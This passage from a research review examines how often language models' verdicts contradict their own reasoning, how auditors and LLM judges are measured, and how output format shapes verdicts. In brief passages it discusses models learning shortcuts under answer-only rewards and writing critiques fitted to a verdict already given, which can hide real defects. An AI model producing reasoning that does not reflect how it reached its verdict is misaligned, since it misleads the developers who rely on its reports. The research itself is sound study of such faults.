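An auditor makes mistakes, so it needs testing on cases whose correct labels are known. The two most useful figures are its *recall*, the share of inconsistent cases it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of consistent cases it flags. *Precision*, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on how common inconsistency is in the test set.

Santano built a set of 60 labelled transcripts from one safety evaluation. The consistent transcripts were unmodified outputs from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the inconsistent ones were real transcripts in which Santano had edited either the reasoning or the answer. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, the scanner had an overall precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71. With the same prompt, precision and recall were 0.73 and 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.92 and 0.39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Opus assigned none of the five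 cases of contradictory reasoning to the right subtype.

The recall of 0.71 may understate how well the scanner detects inconsistency in general, because it probably counts as misses some transcripts that the scanner flagged but put under the wrong subtype. Opus recognised all 15 of the ordinary consistent transcripts, and 94% of the transcripts it called consistent really were. That percentage matches 15 out of 16, which suggests that Opus passed only about one faulty transcript as consistent. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since no false alarms among 15 consistent transcripts is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

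Hu and colleagues tested VERA by *mutation*, a technique from software testing. They took records with no serious errors, planted one error in each, and checked whether the right stage flagged it. They used 13 kinds of edit, such as deleting a step from the trace or reversing the verdict. One edit changes both the verdict and the vulnerability assessment, so that the two still agree but no longer fit the trace.

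Stage 8 caught every planted error of its type for all five kinds of vulnerability, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 2%. When an LLM did the whole audit on the same records, it caught 75% to 100% of these errors, depending on the model and the vulnerability, with false-alarm rates of up to 19%. VERA's own stages that depend on an LLM were also much weaker. With GPT-4.1, stage 2 caught only 20% to 47% of the unsupported assumptions.

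The near-zero false-alarm rates don't show how often VERA wrongly flags an ordinary sound record. Hu and colleagues preferred records that VERA had already passed without errors, and they excluded errors that were present before the edit. A program that passed a record once will pass it again unless the edit affects what it checks. Recall raises a similar concern, because stage 8 looks specifically for a reversed verdict field. Hu and colleagues defend their test by pointing out that almost all the errors that three LLMs described in 3,000 unedited records fit the study's error categories. This is evidence that such errors occur, but not that real ones are as easy to spot as planted ones.

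*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) gives better estimates of false alarms. Its test set has 3,000 real reports on cancer scans and 8,500 copies with an error planted in the conclusion. The errors include the wrong side of the body, the wrong organ, the wrong severity, and a conclusion taken from another report. Llama 3.3 70B, using its best prompt that contained no examples, caught 84.6% of the errors and raised false alarms on 14.2% of the real reports. A model with 15 million parameters, trained on reports from the same hospitals and on the same kinds of planted error, caught 94.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on 5.8% of the real reports.

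Asking an auditor to name the type of error as well as detect it can raise its false-alarm rate. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 18.1% to 42.5%, although Qwen3 32B's fell slightly. Measuring false alarms again after adding error subtypes to the prompt would show whether the rate had changed. Some of these false alarms may be correct detections, because Warr and colleagues treated every original report as consistent and radiologists occasionally make mistakes.

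Human labels are an alternative to planted errors, but the samples are often tiny. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLMs judged whether passages from court documents supported an outcome and were sufficient for it. Most reached only "fair" agreement with a legal expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and even that was uncertain because there were only 30 documents. *Solver to System* (2026) compared an LLM judge with an expert on 20 explanations of why simulation code was invalid. The judge found incorrect claims in six of the ten explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the expert found them in four. This tested the truth of the findings rather than consistency, but it suggests the same tendency to flag too much.

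### Correcting the measured rate

Once the auditor's recall and false-alarm rate are known, they can be used to correct the rate of inconsistency it reports. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real cases that the auditor caught and sound outputs that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

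If we take Santano's recall of 0.71 at face value and assume a false-alarm rate of 3%, then when the auditor flags 10% of outputs, the estimated true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.68, or about 10.3%, because the missed cases and the false alarms almost cancel out. If it flags 5%, the estimate is 0.02 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9%, because false alarms now make up more than half of the flags. The table repeats the calculation for other auditors. A dash means that false alarms alone could account for every flag.

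| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | True rate if it flags 10% | True rate if it flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santano's recall, assumed false alarms | 71% | 3% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Santano's recall, no false alarms | 71% | 0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Warr and colleagues' small trained model | 94.7% | 5.8% | 4.7% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B, shown examples | 65.6% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 84.6% | 14.2% | – | – |

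When inconsistency is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. An auditor that performs as Llama 3.3 70B did in that test could flag 10% of a model's outputs even if every verdict followed from its findings. High precision on a test set is weak evidence of high precision in ordinary use, because test sets contain many more inconsistent cases. In the 5% example, only about 42% of the flags would be correct.

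The correction assumes that the auditor does as well on real outputs as it did in the test. That is doubtful if the real outputs are longer, come from another field or contain subtler mismatches. The best safeguard is for people to label a random sample of the outputs under study, including some that the auditor did not flag. In the 5% example, however, a person would have to read about 110 unflagged outputs, on average, to find one inconsistency that the auditor missed.

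## How often do models contradict their own analysis?

Published rates run from under 1% of outputs to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Some count only a verdict that conflicts with the analysis, while others also include analysis that is vague or very short, or that never reaches a conclusion. For the larger models in these studies, most rates on text tasks fall between about 1% and 15%.

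### Verdicts on code

Jin and Chen gave five models more than 1,400 short Python programs, half correct and half with a known bug. One prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A longer prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was NO, an explanation and a corrected program. Together, the prompts produced roughly 2,800 outputs per model. The table shows how often four of the models contradicted themselves, and in which direction.

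| Model | Contradictions | Share of outputs | Rejected code that the explanation approved | Accepted code that the explanation faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | about 2% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | about 5% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | about 3.5% | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 158 | about 5.5% | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a more even split between the two directions. All five models are now out of date.

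The shares in the table are probably too low. The longer prompt did not ask for an explanation after a YES, so many of its outputs contained nothing that could contradict the verdict. The short prompt always asked for an explanation, so it gives a better estimate. With that prompt, 24 of GPT-4o's roughly 1,400 explanations (1.7%) either contradicted the verdict or were too unclear to support it, compared with 185 of Gemini's (13%).

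Counting unclear explanations as inconsistent makes the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o much larger. Over both prompts, Gemini had 313 inconsistent explanations, about five times GPT-4o's 63. But only 147 of Gemini's were contradictions, about 2.4 times GPT-4o's 61. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may also come from its role as the auditor.

### Reasoning followed by an answer

In many tests, a model has to reason step by step and then choose one of several options. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion, which researchers can compare with the option the model chose.

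Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this for about 65,000 answers from six open-weight models to questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the non-English answers into English, removed the final choice, and used Llama 4 Scout to identify which option the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a mismatch if that option differed from the original choice or if the reasoning was inconclusive. The table gives the range across the six models.

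| Language | Mismatch rate | Rate when the answer was right | Rate when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Mismatches were much more common when the final answer was wrong. Longer reasoning seemed to reduce them a little. Qwen3-32B had a lower mismatch rate in its thinking mode than in its ordinary mode in every language except Ukrainian.

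Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that mismatches were about twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. Korean accounts for part of this gap. The average rate for non-Latin languages was 1.9 to 3.2 times the rate for English and Spanish, depending on the model, but 1.6 to 2.2 times when Korean is excluded.

Korean is also the only language in which mismatches were common even when the answer was right. The models may reason less coherently in Korean, but the translation into English could have lost part of the argument. The researchers report checking the translations of 30 Spanish answers and finding errors in two, but this is little evidence about the quality of the Korean translations.

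Santano ran the transcript scanner on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. When the models gave open-ended advice on moral dilemmas involving unfamiliar beings, the scanner flagged about 1% of the answers from DeepSeek and Gemini and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. In a multiple-choice test about which stage of the models' development a piece of text would come from, it flagged 26% of Gemini's answers, 15% of DeepSeek's and 7% of gpt-oss-120b's. In another multiple-choice test, about the models' capacity to influence people, it flagged 17% of DeepSeek's answers and 6% of Gemini's.

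The rates were higher for multiple choice in two of the three models and lower in the third, gpt-oss-120b. Santano suggests that some models cut their reasoning short when they only have to give a letter. This is plausible, but the tests also covered different subjects, so the format may not be the cause.

These samples are small. Santano's lowest rate, 0%, comes from a test with a single scenario. The other tests had 100 questions each, and 26 flags out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 35%. The scanner's own test is also compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 18%, which could account for every result except the 26%.

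The highest rates come from questions about images. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer in the right format. They used GPT-5 to check whether each model's answer was consistent with its reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent on 8.1% of visual perception questions and on 9.9% to 16.3% of questions in four sets of maths problems and puzzles. Qwen2-VL-2B, the smallest model, was inconsistent on 17.8% of the perception questions and on 100% of the questions in one set of puzzles.

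In one of the perception questions, a model had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It reasoned that the trailer was closer, but then answered "traffic cone". Cao and colleagues also examined about 719,000 outputs from the early, middle and late stages of training. Inconsistency persisted as training continued, and it often became more common.

### Missing conclusions and misread answers

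Cao and colleagues counted an output as inconsistent if the reasoning supported a different answer from the one given, or if GPT-5 could find no conclusion in the reasoning. They note that smaller models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, so Qwen2-VL-2B's 100% inconsistency rate probably includes some outputs with no conclusion.

Santano's rates have a similar problem, because most of the flags were for reasoning that was absent or too thin to have produced the answer. Reversals were much rarer. Gemini's 26% came mainly from flags for thin reasoning, but Santano had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, which may have left out detail that was in the original.

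Some of the flags look like real contradictions. In one case, Gemini saw part of a software build file and had to choose the stage of development it would come from. According to the summary, Gemini first leaned towards pretraining, then decided that the wording of the question pointed to an evaluation, but it still answered "pretraining". Even here, the summary may have left out a final change of mind.

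A program that extracts the final answer can also get it wrong. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to outputs from five reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Different rules could extract different answers from the same output, or none. In one example, one rule found no answer. Another could not parse the formatting of the final answer and picked up an earlier one from the reasoning. A third took the letter C from a unit of measurement and recorded it as option C. A consistency check that used this third rule could report a contradiction that isn't in the output.

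Jo and colleagues propose showing the model its own output and asking for the answer again. For Qwen3-32B, this raised measured accuracy from 82.1% with the best extraction rule to 87.1%. For the other four models, the gain was 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points. When the two methods disagreed, human readers sided with the new answer far more often. But the method is less suitable for measuring contradictions because the new answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated explicitly, which could hide a real contradiction or create a false one.

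Truncated reasoning is another source of false contradictions. In Jo and colleagues' study, which limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs stopped before the reasoning was complete, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. A program that extracts an answer from such an output may mistake a passing idea for the verdict. These percentages are at least about as large as the mismatch rates that Ovalle and colleagues found in English, so the way a study handles unfinished outputs could easily double the mismatch rate it reports.

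Truncation might also explain a discrepancy in Cao and colleagues' results. They give Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate on MathVision, a set of illustrated maths problems, as 15.8% in one table, but the categories in another add up to 60.7%. They don't explain the difference. Their formula for the rate includes only outputs with readable reasoning and a readable answer, and they limited responses to 512 tokens when training on maths, so the higher figure may include many outputs that were cut off.

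Automated judges make mistakes too. In 24 cases where human annotators agreed with each other about which answer the reasoning implied, Llama 4 Scout agreed with them in only 15. Ovalle and colleagues describe a model that considered four statements about population growth, rejected A, B and C, and chose D. The judge decided that the reasoning supported A, even though the model had written that part of A was false. This looks like the judge's error, not the model's.

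In another of their examples, the reasoning ended undecided between 40% and 55%. That is a weakness, but the reasoning doesn't contradict either answer. Studies would be easier to compare if they separately reported conflicting conclusions, missing conclusions, and outputs that the software could not read.

### Grades and peer reviews

Contradictions are harder to identify when the verdict is a score, because an analysis rarely implies an exact number. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on grading 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. Each model had a marking scheme and had to analyse the answer before scoring it. The scores differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26.3% of answers for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 28.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 41.1% for GPT-5.2 and 48.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A second human grader marked 50 of the answers and never differed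 from the expert by that much.

These are rates of inaccurate scores, and a score can be inaccurate without contradicting the analysis. But in two of the four cases that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini 3 Pro named the student's key error and still gave far too many marks:

- A student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it should have been sin 2x. Gemini called this a major error and gave the answer 11 out of 14. The expert gave it 2.
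- A student showed that a sequence was geometric for only the first few terms and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both problems and gave the answer 10 out of 14. The expert gave it 5.

Whether the first score contradicts the finding depends on the marking rule. Gemini gave credit for later steps that were sound apart from the original error, which is a common way to mark maths. The expert's marking scheme treated the error as invalidating the later parts of the question. Gemini's score roughly follows from its findings under the first rule but not the second, so its mistake seems to be using the wrong rule.

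Two selected cases can't show how often models contradict their own analysis. Gemini's score was at least two points off on 64 answers, and Mao and colleagues attribute 26 of these to disagreement about how severely to penalise an error. That category doesn't separate errors that Gemini named from errors it missed.

Peer reviews contain both a list of weaknesses and a rating, so they might show whether a model's verdict matches its own findings. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) used five models to generate 11,000 reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers. They found that the models' ratings skewed positive, yet on the 2025 papers, four of the five models listed more weaknesses than human reviewers did. GPT-5 listed the most, averaging 10.2 per review, compared with 5.6 for humans.

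GPT-5 also listed twice as many strengths as the human reviewers (7.7 against 3.7), so this may not be a contradiction. It listed 1.3 weaknesses for every strength, while the humans listed 1.5. DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5-9B listed even fewer, between 0.8 and 1.1. By this measure, all four models should give higher ratings than humans.

The number of weaknesses is also a poor guide to the verdict in human reviews. Accepted papers averaged 5.2 weaknesses and rejected papers 5.9. A reviewer can reasonably accept a paper with ten minor faults and reject one with a single fatal flaw, so an auditor would have to consider how severe each weakness is before calling a rating inconsistent.

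Żurawicki and colleagues also found that, for every model except GPT-5, ratings of the same papers under two prompts barely agreed. This suggests that the ratings depended little on the papers. It does not show that the ratings contradicted the reviews, because the text of the reviews also changed between prompts.

### Which side is right?

Cao and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning and final answer were inconsistent, the final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied. In the example above, the traffic cone was indeed closer to the camera. The researchers attribute this pattern to training that rewards only the final answer, which lets a model learn shortcuts to the right answer without learning to reason its way there.

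The table compares the accuracy of final answers in consistent and inconsistent outputs. The rows for Qwen3-32B combine the accuracy and mismatch rates that Ovalle and colleagues report.

| Model and task | Inconsistent outputs | Final answer right when inconsistent | Final answer right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual puzzles | 16.5% | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after consistency training, visual perception | 8.8% | 68% | 79% |
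| Qwen3-32B, English questions | 2.2% | 47% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, Korean questions | 9.8% | 59% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B, Hindi questions | 4.4% | 18% | 81% |

On the visual puzzles, the final answer was right in 78% of the outputs where it differed from the answer implied by the reasoning. The implied answer was therefore right in at most 22% of them. Inconsistency didn't indicate a wrong final answer, since final answers were right slightly more often in these outputs than in consistent ones.

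When Qwen3-32B's reasoning did not match its answer in English, the answer was right only about half the time, compared with 88% when they matched. A mismatch was therefore a good reason to check the answer, but not to favor either the answer or the reasoning. In Hindi, the answer was wrong in 82% of mismatches. The reasoning may have pointed to the right option in some of these, but with four options, both could easily have been wrong.

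For code review, Jin and Chen report the direction of the contradictions but not whether the verdict or the explanation was right. The models' overall error rates give some indication. With the short prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 77% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and 7% of the buggy ones. The set had equal numbers of each, so about 91% of the accepted programs were correct. That share was probably lower when the explanation criticised the code, but some of those criticisms may have been unfounded. In outputs with explanations, the five models rejected correct code 4,190 times. They claimed a logic error in nearly half of these cases, often without giving an input on which the code would fail.

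GPT-4o's contradictions mostly went the other way, with the model rejecting code that its explanation approved. Using the same prompt, it rejected all the buggy HumanEval programs but also 58.5% of the correct ones, so about 37% of its rejections were mistaken. That share was presumably higher among the rejections where its explanation approved of the code. When verdict and explanation conflicted, Gemini's verdicts may therefore have been more reliable than its explanations, while GPT-4o's explanations may often have been right and its verdicts wrong. Confirming this would require breaking down the contradictions by whether the code was correct.

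In the two maths-grading cases, the findings were right and the score was too high by the expert's standard. Peer review provides some indirect evidence in the other direction. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three open-weight models rate 1,500 conference submissions using checklists. In one version, the model chose its own rating. In the other, it judged whether the paper met each item on the checklist. The paper gained a point for each merit and lost a point for each fault, and the total was converted to a scale from 1 to 10.

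In every comparison, the calculated ratings were further from the average human rating than the ratings the models chose freely. Their root-mean-square error was 3.9 to 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 to 3.7 for the freely chosen ratings. Calculated ratings are consistent with the findings by design, so consistency did not make the ratings more accurate here. The scoring rule may partly explain the larger errors, because it gave a minor fault the same weight as a fatal one. The two kinds of rating came from separate runs, so they cannot be compared within a single review to see which was right.

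## Do the order and format of the output change the result?

The order and format of an output can change both the verdict and how well it matches the model's findings. The same model may judge the same work differently if the prompt asks for a score instead of true or false, asks for the verdict before the critique, or asks for an explanation. Some formats make verdicts and critiques agree more often without making the verdicts much more accurate.

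### Three changes to one prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. In their standard prompt, the judge checks an answer against one item from a marking scheme, writing a critique and then a verdict of true or false. They changed one feature of this prompt at a time and tested each change in eight settings. The settings were the combinations of two judges (Qwen2.5 3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B), two small models that wrote the answers, and two subjects (medicine and science). The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models.

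| Change | Critique supports verdict | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before critique | More often in 7 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Least affected by stricter or looser instructions in 7 of 8 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Less often in 7 of 8 | Mostly higher for the 3B judge, lower for the 20B judge | Higher in 7 of 8 |
| All items in one call | Much less often for the 3B judge, mixed for the 20B judge | Lower in 7 of 8 | Repeated verdicts agreed less in 7 of 8 |

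One of the three formats in the first row has no critique. The result of seven out of eight is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight settings involve only two judges.

Scores may be less consistent because a critique rarely implies an exact number, whereas one missing requirement is enough for "false". The auditor also judged scores by a different rule, so the two consistency rates are not strictly comparable. The order differed too, with the score placed before the explanation, but putting the verdict first generally improved consistency, so this probably doesn't explain why scores did worse.

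Scores are more stable than true/false verdicts partly because of how agreement was measured. Zhang and colleagues repeated each judgement five times and calculated agreement as one minus the difference between two verdicts, with verdicts scaled from 0 to 1. Scores of 5 and 6 out of 10 therefore have an agreement of 0.9, while a "true" and a "false" have an agreement of 0.

To test stability in the first row, the researchers told the judge either to count only what the answer states directly or to accept what it reasonably implies, and checked whether the verdict changed. A judge that ignored these instructions would look perfectly stable, so this result needs a similar caution.

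Judging all the items in one call hurt the smaller judge most. The 3B judge gave more "true" verdicts at every position in the list, especially near the start and in the middle, while the 20B judge changed much less. The single call also affected the rewards that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the verdicts to train the answering models. The table shows how often two answers to the same question received identical rewards when Qwen3 1.7B was the answering model.

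| Judge and subject | Items judged separately | Items judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, science | 26.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 28.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, medicine | 38.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 34.8% | 35.9% |

The large increase occurred with only one judge and in one subject, although the 3B judge showed a similar jump in science, from 32.5% to 57.0%, with the other answering model. When this happens, a training method that relies on differences between rewards has much less to learn from.

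### Does the critique shape the verdict, or the verdict the critique?

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on verdict-first judgements had the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. The advantage was clearest with the 3B judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. To explain the results, they suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge, and that writing the verdict first prevents this.

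This explanation doesn't account for the better consistency, though. If a judge writes a bad critique and then bases a bad verdict on it, the two still agree, so misleading critiques should make critique-first outputs less accurate but not less consistent.

If the model wrote its critique to fit the verdict, that would explain the consistency more directly. Suppose the payments review opened with "meets the requirement". The model would then be continuing a text that had already approved the function, so it might list reasons for approval and leave out the three defects. The review would pass a consistency check, but the developer would not see the contradiction that could have revealed the mistake.

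Research on answers that form before the reasoning offers some evidence for both explanations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models on four tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A linear probe applied just before the written reasoning began predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The main exception was logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most. For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning raised accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probe's AUROC was 0.878.

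Predicting an answer early doesn't prove that the model has settled on it, because sound reasoning about an easy question will usually reach the same answer. So Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in correct outputs with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The models mostly didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answers to these questions.

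But reasoning could still mislead the models. When the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Reasoning had helped little on that task overall. This supports the concern that a bad critique can mislead a judge that would have given the right verdict without it.

The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions. Some models invented facts to support the new answer. In one case, steering towards "plausible" led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

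That last failure suggests how critique-first outputs can become inconsistent. If something other than the written critique influences the verdict, the two can disagree. When the verdict comes first, the critique can adapt to it. However, Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. It also had little effect on the answers of the one reasoning model they tested.

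Both effects likely occur, but fitting the critique to the verdict probably explains more of the gain in consistency. A more direct test would be to insert "true" before the critique in one run and "false" in another, then let the judge continue. If it produced equally convincing critiques for both verdicts, verdict-first consistency would be very weak evidence that the verdict was right.

### Asking for an explanation

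Asking for an explanation can change a model's verdict even when the explanation comes after it. Jin and Chen tested three code-review prompts, one that asked only for a verdict and two that also asked for an explanation. All three asked for the verdict first, and the longest also asked for a fix if the verdict was NO. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs in MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

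| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt and almost none with the longest prompt. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, which is about 14 more false alarms for each additional buggy program it caught.

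A misleading critique can't have caused this, because the model had not yet written one. The wording of the longest prompt may have contributed, since it describes what to do after a NO but not after a YES, which could make NO seem like the expected answer. But that wouldn't explain GPT-4o's jump from 35.9% to 74.1%, because the shorter explanation prompt asked for reasons in either case. Asking for explanations also doesn't make every model stricter, as Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when it had to give one.

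Asking for a fix also had mixed effects on consistency. On MBPP, it raised the number of Claude's contradictory or unclear explanations from 60 to 89 but lowered Gemini's from 141 to 97. Gemini's improvement may come partly from the lack of explanations after a YES with the longest prompt.

There is also evidence that explanations help. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 13 models judged six answers to each of 650 questions. Each model compared every pair of answers to a question twice, with the order swapped the second time. A model was unstable on a pair if the swap changed its preference.

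The standard prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues removed the explanation, most judges became less stable. On the harder half of the test, where one model had written all six answers and their quality was similar, Qwen3 30B's instability rose by 52%. A few stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable, because they repeated exactly the same question, while Feng and colleagues swapped the answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but would fail every swap. Explanations could therefore add some random variation while making the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers.

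Feng and colleagues' result shows that text written before a verdict can be useful, but not which order is better, because they never put the explanation after the verdict. They improved the judge further by having it write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair, which reduced instability by 16.1%. Stability isn't the same as accuracy, but across the 13 models, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known answers.

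For code review, these results are a reason not to choose an output format on consistency alone. A team could have the model review the same labelled programs with the verdict first, with the findings first, and with a verdict alone, then compare false acceptances and false rejections as well as contradictions.

### Scores that disagree with comparisons

A judge can also contradict itself across two formats. It might score answer A higher than answer B, then prefer B when it compares them side by side. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They counted a conflict if the judge didn't prefer the higher-scoring answer, or preferred one of two answers with equal scores. The table gives the conflict rate for an ordinary five-point score and for a finer score they calculated from the judge's probabilities.

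| Judge | Five-point score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

To get the finer score, Wang and colleagues ask for a score on a 100-point scale, average the possible scores weighted by how likely the judge is to give each one, and convert the result back to the original scale. This might help distinguish answers that would otherwise get the same score. For example, suppose a judge using a five-point scale is 60% likely to give answer A a 4 and 40% likely to give it a 3, but 55% likely to give answer B a 4 and 45% likely to give it a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 3.6 and 4.45.

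Some of the improvement occurs because finer scores produce fewer ties, and ties can count as conflicts. The new scores were not clearly more accurate. On the five-point scale, they were closer than the ordinary scores to the human-checked reference in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had a conflict rate of 58.8%, about twice that of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised training on mathematics may have weakened the model's ability to judge, but they tested only this pair of models.

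Feng and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in newer judges. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons on 77.7% of the easier pairs but only 41.5% of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable judge when the order of the answers changed, but its scores and comparisons agreed on just 32.5% of the harder pairs. Without ties, random choices would agree 50% of the time, so many of these disagreements are probably ties in one format or the other. Giving two similar answers the same score and then slightly preferring one is a minor inconsistency.

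Wang and colleagues' results favour finer scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that true-or-false verdicts fit their critiques better. The two findings are compatible because a fine score preserves small differences that matter in a comparison but are hard to justify in a critique.

### A shared judgement with different outputs?

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements inside five open-weight models. They compared ratings from 1 to 5 with labels such as yes and no. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Because 3 is the midpoint of the scale, these answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the model clearly rejected the similarity in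 one format and was undecided in the other.

The researchers traced which connections between a model's components carried the difference between a high and a low judgement, separately for ratings and labels. The components involved in both formats were mainly in the middle and later layers, while those specific to one format were mostly near the end of the model. Of the 17 attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) they analysed in Gemma 3 12B, three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

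Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared components form a judgement, which the later components then translate into a rating or a label. When they switched off the shared components, the models could no longer produce sensible ratings. In four of the five models, this usually lowered scores on tests of factual knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components did. In the fifth, Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% with random components switched off, so the shared components in that model do more than form judgements.

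The strongest test copied the activity of the shared components from a prompt with a five-star rating into a prompt where the model would normally answer "No". If these components carry the judgement, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5 7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. The answer changed much less often in the other models. Across the 24 combinations of model and task with results, copying changed more than 90% of answers in six and fewer than half in 16.

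Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the later components, which they think don't always respond to a signal from another format. Steering the shared components along a single direction still changed the output on some tasks where copying all their activity failed, which supports this view. But the researchers acknowledge that the shared components' activity might depend on the format in those cases. Their explanation is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5 7B but less certain for the other four models.

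If the account is right, a model's internal judgement can be better than the rating it writes. On small sets of preference data, reading the judgement directly from the shared components worked better than using the written rating in four of the five models. But on Yelp reviews, where the ratings already matched the site's five stars, a probability-weighted rating like the one in *TrustJudge* worked better. None of these prompts asked for written findings, so it is unknown whether verdicts that contradict the model's own critiques go wrong at the same stage.

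## Can a correct verdict rest on wrong findings?

Correct verdicts often rest on wrong findings, according to studies that check both. A reviewer might reject the payments function because of two invented defects and miss the real one. The verdict would count as correct in an accuracy score, but a developer who relied on the review would change working code and leave the bug in place. The best evidence comes from software security, code review and mathematics, where researchers can compare a model's findings with the code or with errors that experts have marked.

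### The right alarm for the wrong reason

The function with the out-of-date comment, which Hu and colleagues use as their main example for VERA, shows how this can happen. It evicts an entry from a cache in four steps:

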